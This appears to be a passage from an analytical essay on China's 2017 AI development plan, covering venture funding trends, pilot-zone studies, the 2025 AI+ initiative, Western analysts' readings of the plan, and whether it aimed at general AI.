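Chinese companies' share of world funding for AI start-ups rose from 11.3 percent in 2016 to nearly half in 2017, according to figures from the data firm CB Insights reported by China Daily. The usual figure for 2017 is 48 percent, against 38 percent for the United States. At first glance, this rise seems to be strong evidence that the plan had an effect.

However, the timing makes it hard to credit the plan with the 2017 jump in funding. The plan came out more than halfway through the year, and investors take months to negotiate a large round. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, attributes the same jump to the mid-2010s internet boom, with its plentiful venture capital and competition between local governments. A few very large deals also accounted for much of the money. Chinese start-ups received 48 percent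 of global AI start-up funding in only 9 percent of the deals, according to Machine Learning Times. Not all of the money was Chinese, since Peng (2018), in *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*, reports twenty deals with American backers, double the number in 2016.

The size of the jump depends on who is counting. CB Insights' percentages imply that Chinese AI start-ups raised about $0.7 billion in 2016 and $7.3 billion in 2017, a tenfold rise. Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market*, use data from the research firm PitchBook, in which funding only doubled:

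| Year | Venture funding for Chinese AI companies, $ billion | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.6 | 687 |
| 2017 | 11.5 | 932 |
| 2018 | 17.9 | 1,085 |
| 2019 | 10.6 | 962 |
| 2020 | 16.5 | 958 |
| 2021 | 23.3 | 1,408 |
| 2022 | 12.1 | 1,170 |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 1,019 |
| 2024 | 11.0 | 917 |
| 2025 | 10.5 | 1,013 |
| 2026, to 12 April | 9.1 | 286 |

The first full year after the plan, 2018, is a fairer test of its effect than 2017. Chinese funding rose by 56 percent that year, which is consistent with Sheehan's account. But China's share of the world total fell, and ABI Research's *China’s AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* puts the United States back in first place with 52.3 percent. Investors elsewhere, who were not responding to the plan, were also putting more money into AI. In 2019 Chinese funding dropped by 41 percent. Sheehan thinks such documents have most of their effect in the first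 two years or so, which would mean the plan should still have been raising investment then.

Funding peaked in 2021, four years after the plan, and had fallen by two-thirds by 2023. Sheehan's figures, from the Chinese database ITJuzi, show a similar pattern, with about $25 billion in 2021 and $8.6 billion in 2024. He attributes the slump to the government's crackdown on technology companies, the Covid lockdowns of 2022, the departure of dollar funds and officials' early nervousness about chatbots. The 2017 plan doesn't explain the peak or the fall, since it was in force throughout. Sheehan now suspects that China's technology boom of the 2010s was as much a product of the wider economic boom as a cause of it.

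In PitchBook's data, government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. The timing fits the plan well, but the increase may well be part of a broader trend. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) dates the rapid growth of state venture capital in general to 2014 and attributes it to a reform of the Budget Law. Beraja and colleagues find that local governments set up an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but only 115 a year since 2019, so the surge in new funds was well under way before the plan and ended soon after it.

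Beraja and colleagues do support one part of the call-and-response account, the claim that private money follows the state's lead. They found that the government invested first in 71 percent of the 4,115 AI firms that had both government and private venture money, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Private investors may have taken the state's investment as a sign of official favour, or they may have liked the same firms for their own reasons and invested later. AI firms received 23 percent of the government funds' money and 21 percent of the private funds', so state investors hardly favoured AI more than private ones did. Both shares depend on a very broad definition of an AI firm, under which China has 1.4 million of them.

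### Cities with and without a pilot zone

Economists have tried to estimate causal effects using a programme, begun by MOST in 2019, that names certain cities as AI pilot zones. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* records the ministry's approval of Chengdu, Chongqing, Jinan and Xi'an in early 2020. Because some cities joined and others did not, researchers can use a difference-in-differences design. They measure how much a city changed after it became a zone and subtract the change over the same years in cities outside the programme. The result is the effect of the designation, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

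*Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (2026) applies this design to 283 cities from 2010 to 2023. Designation raised a composite index of urban resilience by 0.038, with the largest gain, 0.048, in infrastructure. Economists using the same method have also found gains in green economic efficiency and in "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's slogan for growth through technology.

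These results are weak evidence about AI. The outcomes are only distantly related to AI research or sales, and it is a little suspicious that designation seems to improve almost every outcome economists measure. MOST did not choose cities at random. The four above are a centrally governed municipality and three provincial capitals, which may have been improving faster than smaller cities for other reasons, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. Even a perfect study of this kind would miss the plan's national effect. Mayors everywhere could read the plan, and comparing designated cities with others cancels out any effect it had on all cities equally.

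### AI+ and the shortage of local money

In August 2025 the State Council issued another call, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), which covers the "AI+" initiative in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The new targets are for adoption rates, not industry size. "New generation" smart devices and AI agents are to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030.

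Singer reads the 90 percent figure as meaning AI in 90 percent of wide swaths of the economy. The text is narrower, since it refers to devices and agents, but it doesn't specify what the 90 percent is a share of. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law or policy, and got different answers. The State Council counts AI-equipped phones and computers among the devices, so a generous count could reach 90 percent even if most factories had changed very little.

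The initiative doesn't specify a sum either. It calls for more fiscal support and "patient capital" but leaves others to find the money, which is harder than it was in 2017. Local governments used to earn a great deal from land sales, but that income has fallen with the housing market. Sheehan cites Rhodium Group estimates that government revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Some local governments have stopped paying employees and contractors on time. Sheehan also doubts that private investors will be as eager to invest again after the crackdown. The work is also harder. A restaurant could join a delivery app in the 2010s with little effort, but a hospital may need years to fit AI into its routines and meet the regulations.

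Sheehan concludes that the old method will probably not work as well this time, and Singer agrees. Sheehan also gives the counterargument that rich cities such as Shenzhen and Shanghai still have money, and that some useful measures cost almost nothing, such as opening publicly funded data or giving officials political cover to experiment.

The state has also found ways to act without relying on city budgets. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes a shift since about 2021–2022 from direct spending to mandates, targeted credit and procurement rules, which move much of the cost onto companies and banks. The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, fits this description. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, against six in the previous plan, and notes a separate AI+ action plan. The new five-year plan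 supports government purchases of computing services. Some banks aim to increase their lending to innovative companies by around 30 percent. Triolo, who in 2019 stressed how little companies needed the state, now describes Beijing as building the "financial plumbing" for AI.

Companies are responding to these incentives. Charles Sun points out in the same forum that Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts increasingly required it. Cities, however, have less room to act on their own. They raced to build data centres that often had too few users, and Kendra Schaefer reads the five-year plan as giving Beijing more say over where the centres go. In 2017, such waste was accepted as a consequence of local initiative.

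Private investors have returned sooner than Sheehan expected, investing almost as much between January and mid-April 2026 as in all of 2025. But four companies, Rokid, Earendil Labs, Moonshot AI and StepFun, received about 45 percent of that 2026 money. Sheehan had doubts about the many small, specialised firms that would have to fit AI into factories and hospitals, and so far the new money has largely gone to other companies.

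## How Western analysts read the plan, at first and later

The four translators published an analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), alongside their translation. They disagreed on how to read the plan, and the analysis has three signed parts.

### The translators' three readings

Rogier Creemers placed the plan in the tradition of Chinese development planning, in which the leadership names the main problem of the age and derives smaller problems from it. In 2017 the main problem was the gap between the nation's material needs and its productivity, and AI was a new tool for solving some of the smaller ones. Creemers thought the plan was "not a moonshot", because a moonshot has one clear objective. He thought it was more like a wish list, with little on how to achieve its goals except by spending money. He also thought some phrases were there only to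 placate parts of the bureaucracy.

Creemers also warned against dismissing the plan, since officials had used up real political capital in drafting it and would put considerable resources into carrying it out. But he thought it equally wrong to see it only as a "ploy for world domination". The drafters' main concerns were domestic, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country, and military modernisation was one goal among several.

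Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued that the plan served the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which they described as waning. The plan tied AI to nearly every other science programme and gave the ministry a new office. They did not expect officials to lead the technology's development, since companies had the data and could pay for the best people. China would probably be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, they wrote, "though it may not be a government plan that makes the difference". They also doubted that one country could lead in AI as a whole. A Chinese company with the world's best software for processing Chinese, for example, could not necessarily sell the same service in other languages.

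The plan doesn't seem to have secured the Ministry of Science and Technology's position for long. The Cyberspace Administration took over most of the rule-making, and Ding noted in 2023 that a reorganisation had given the ministry more say over the general direction of science policy but taken away its management of large research grants.

Elsa Kania took the plan's detail as a sign that the leadership was serious. Kania saw an extensive agenda with "sustained focus and significant funding", though the funding claim is the weakest part of this reading because the State Council had not named a sum. Kania also thought China might lead the AI revolution, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". The other two readings did not raise that possibility, which soon dominated the American discussion. Kania also gave the most space to military use, but cautioned that civilian breakthroughs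 would not always be easy to repurpose.

### The "Sputnik moment"

At the start of November 2017, Eric Schmidt spoke at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He was chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and of a board that advised the Pentagon. He said of the Chinese plan, "I actually read it," according to the think tank's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). He then summarised the plan by its three dates.

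Other accounts were even less exact. The Washington Examiner's *Google*, which drew on a Pentagon news service to report on the speech, listed overtaking the United States as soon as 2020 among China's stated goals. A month later, CNAS's commentary *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) stated that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025.

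| Deadline | The plan, in DigiChina's translation | Schmidt's summary | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | China "will have caught up" | Overtaking the United States (Washington Examiner) |
| 2025 | "Some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | China "will be better than us" | Leading the world (CNAS commentary) |
| 2030 | World-leading levels; the "primary" innovation center | China "will dominate the industries of AI" | |

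Schmidt paraphrased the 2020 goal fairly. For 2025, he left out the word "some", which turned a modest target into a claim of superiority. He also added the comparison with "us", since the plan never mentions the United States by name. He presented the goals as things that would happen.

Schmidt doesn't seem to have believed the plan's timetable himself. Later in the same session, an audience member asked about the next five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue but that China would catch up very quickly, so the two might "possibly" be level by the end of that period. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. On this forecast, the two might be level in late 2022, two years after the date he had just taken from the plan. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) used the plan's timetable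 in its headline.

Schmidt used the plan to argue for changes in American policy. The United States had no national AI strategy, and he compared the moment to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, which led to the creation of NASA. He wanted more money for basic research, which President Trump's budget proposal would have cut, and visas for foreign computer scientists, including Iranians. "I don't care how we get there," he said, whether the motive was fear or a wish to lead.

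Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, made the same comparison in a Breaking Defense interview reposted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017). He found it "quite stunning" that the Chinese expected AI to boost economic growth by 26 percent by 2030, an estimate that does not appear in the plan.

By 2019, Americans were worried about how China organised its AI effort as well as about the plan's target dates. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) quotes a 2019 report on AI and national security that Sayler wrote for the US Congress. Sayler wrote that most analysts saw a "distinct advantage" for China in its "unified, whole-of-government effort". Sayler was reporting other people's opinions, but the passage shows how common the belief in a coordinated Chinese campaign had become.

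### Corrections by China specialists

In October 2019 DigiChina published a report with contributions from 14 specialists. Its introduction, *AI Policy and China*, suggests that even the plan's drafters might admit that their dates were "educated guesses". The list of articles on DigiChina's site gives an idea of how far the specialists had moved from the picture of a unified campaign. Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner wrote about China's persistent dependence on foreign technology. Jordan Schneider asked whether an "AI winter", a collapse in enthusiasm and funding, was coming. Karman Lucero argued that government plans, combined with political tightening, had become an obstacle to governing AI.

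In DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* (2019), Mei Nelson reports a May 2019 speech by Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Gao named four shortcomings: basic research and original algorithms, core components, open-source platforms, and top talent. The State Council had listed much the same weaknesses in 2017, and Nelson inferred that China had made little significant progress on them. But two years is a short time to fix basic research, and a senior scientist has good reason to emphasize whatever still needs funding. Gao was right about platforms, at least. In a survey that Ding cites, only about 3 percent of Chinese computer vision researchers and students chose domestic software frameworks as late as 2021, and nearly everyone else used American ones.

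Zeng argued directly against the idea of a unified effort, and the best evidence is the timing of local plans. Fourteen provinces had issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its own. All fourteen then published more. Zeng thinks some of them relabelled old plans to get central support, and that foreign observers mistook this for a whole nation following orders.

Beijing also did little to coordinate the provinces' targets. Eleven provinces together planned core AI industries worth 344 billion yuan by 2020, more than double the State Council's target for the whole country. Shanghai's target of 100 billion and Sichuan's of 50 billion would together have met the national target. Local governments competed for the same engineers and companies, and four central agencies competed for control of AI policy. Some firms called themselves AI companies mainly to collect subsidies.

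Zeng concludes that the 2017 plan raised existing local initiatives to national level, and so was a "bottom-up" development. The chronology doesn't quite prove this. By Zeng's account, four central bodies had jointly issued an "Internet+" plan for AI in May 2016, and Beijing's wider Internet+ campaign began in 2015. Some provinces with early plans may therefore have been responding to an earlier call from the central government. Zeng's main example, a Guangdong plan of February 2016, was for "intelligent manufacturing", which may not have involved much AI.

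Zeng also claims that race analyses "vastly exaggerate" how far Chinese AI had advanced. That claim needs evidence beyond Beijing's weak control, because a badly coordinated country can still have excellent companies. Zeng credits the industry's rapid growth to private firms chasing profits, so an analyst could accept the article's account of Beijing's weak control and still expect China to catch up.

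Ding described a simpler mistake in 2023. When China made AI a strategic priority in 2017, many Western observers "just assumed that meant China was a leader". The plan's own list of weaknesses gave readers reason to doubt this. Ding also thought observers focused too much on invention and too little on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. By his count, about 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, against about 100 in China. This count is a rough measure of how many ordinary AI engineers a country can train.

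An essay in the China Leadership Monitor makes a similar criticism of *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a report by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Schmidt. The essay adds that Chinese leaders share the preoccupation with invention, and gives the plan's 2030 goal as an example.

### Ding's argument after DeepSeek

Ding's point about priority and leadership still holds, because DeepSeek's 2025 releases can't show that China was ahead in 2017. His broader claim, that people overestimated China's capabilities, was reasonable in mid-2023 but holds less well now, because the lag he estimated for language models has shrunk by more than half and Chinese companies lead in open-weight models.

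Some of Ding's explanations also look weaker now. He argued that labs at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet commercial performance targets, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind were free to experiment. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, may not have faced that pressure, but the success of Alibaba's Qwen models is harder to reconcile with his argument. Ding also said that open-source methods, which spread a technology faster, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". Within two years, Chinese companies were among the main suppliers of open models.

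The argument about diffusion has held up better, since a country can publish some of the best models in the world and still have trouble getting hospitals and factories to use them. State-owned enterprises and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but a few months later Ding's newsletter carried an account, which Sheehan quotes, describing that adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

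Schmidt's dates were still too early. The five years in his milder forecast ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and the best models were still American at the end of 2025. China caught up more slowly than Schmidt's summary of the plan suggested, but faster than Ding's remarks did.

### Whether the plan aimed at general AI

More recently, analysts have disagreed about what the State Council was trying to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI was an implicit goal from 2017 and has since become explicit. Much of the argument that it was already a goal in 2017 depends on one phrase, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论.

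The two full English translations render this phrase differently. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory". DigiChina translates it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which also changes "mathematical models" (数学模型) to "data models". Readers of DigiChina's translation, the better known of the two, would not guess that the phrase might refer to AGI.

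The difficulty is the word 通用, which means "general-purpose" or "in common use". Chinese has no spaces between words, so 通用 can modify either AI, giving "mathematical models of general AI", or the models, giving "general-purpose mathematical models for AI". The State Council used 通用 five other times in the plan, for chips, software, standards, a computing architecture and computing paradigms. Each time it means general-purpose or shared, which supports DigiChina's translation.

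The word order supports Johnson's reading. In the same box of research topics, the entry on swarm intelligence has 群体智能通用计算范式, which puts 通用 after "swarm intelligence" and directly before "computing paradigms". To describe the models as general-purpose using the same order, the drafters would have written 人工智能通用数学模型 in the disputed phrase. Instead they put 通用 before "AI", and 通用人工智能 is now the usual Chinese term for AGI. "General AI" is probably the better translation, though in 2017 it could have meant only AI that is not limited to one task.

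Even so, a single phrase can't support the claim that general AI was a core aim of the plan. The phrase is the last of five topics in the first of eight entries on basic theory, and the goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 do not include it. Johnson also quotes a call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but in machine learning, generalisation means performing well on examples outside the training data, which every developer wants. In a more striking passage that Johnson does not quote, the drafters hoped for systems whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but they were writing about people and machines working together.

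Johnson is also inconsistent. He writes later in the article that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming 通用人工智能, although the phrase he quoted from the plan contains those characters.

The evidence that Chinese officials supported general AI by name is better for the years after 2017, and most of it comes from cities. The Beijing city government and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020. In May 2023 the city published measures that included exploring "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025.

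The evidence from national policy is thinner. Johnson cites a June 2025 meeting at which China's industry ministry called for "general large models" (通用大模型), but the ministry was contrasting these with industry-specific models, so 通用 here just means general-purpose. He also argues that the State Council's AI+ initiative of August 2025 "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark" because it promoted AI agents and foundation models.

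Sheehan reads the AI+ document in nearly the opposite way. The State Council does not mention AGI as the source of the changes it wants, and gives fairly little attention to frontier research. The analyst Julian Gewirtz has raised the doubt that the public emphasis on applications might be meant to hide work on AGI, and Sheehan agrees that nobody can rule out a large hidden programme. But he expects AI+ to be the Party's biggest effort in the coming years to direct scarce money, chips and talent, and it directs them towards applications. A misleading document would also waste resources, because mayors and companies act on the published text and would invest in the wrong things.

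Johnson argues that Beijing does not have to choose between frontier research and wide adoption, since each supports the other. That may well be true. If so, a policy document promoting applications can't establish how much China is investing in AGI. What laboratories spend and build would be better evidence.

In the AI+ initiative, the State Council set adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 and a broader goal for 2035, by which time China is to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". Sheehan wrote that these years and targets were "guaranteed to be used by U.S. politicians" as proof that China has a plan to dominate one sector after another. The AI+ targets are even weaker evidence of a timetable for overtaking the United States than the 2017 goals, because they no longer measure China's progress against the rest of the world.
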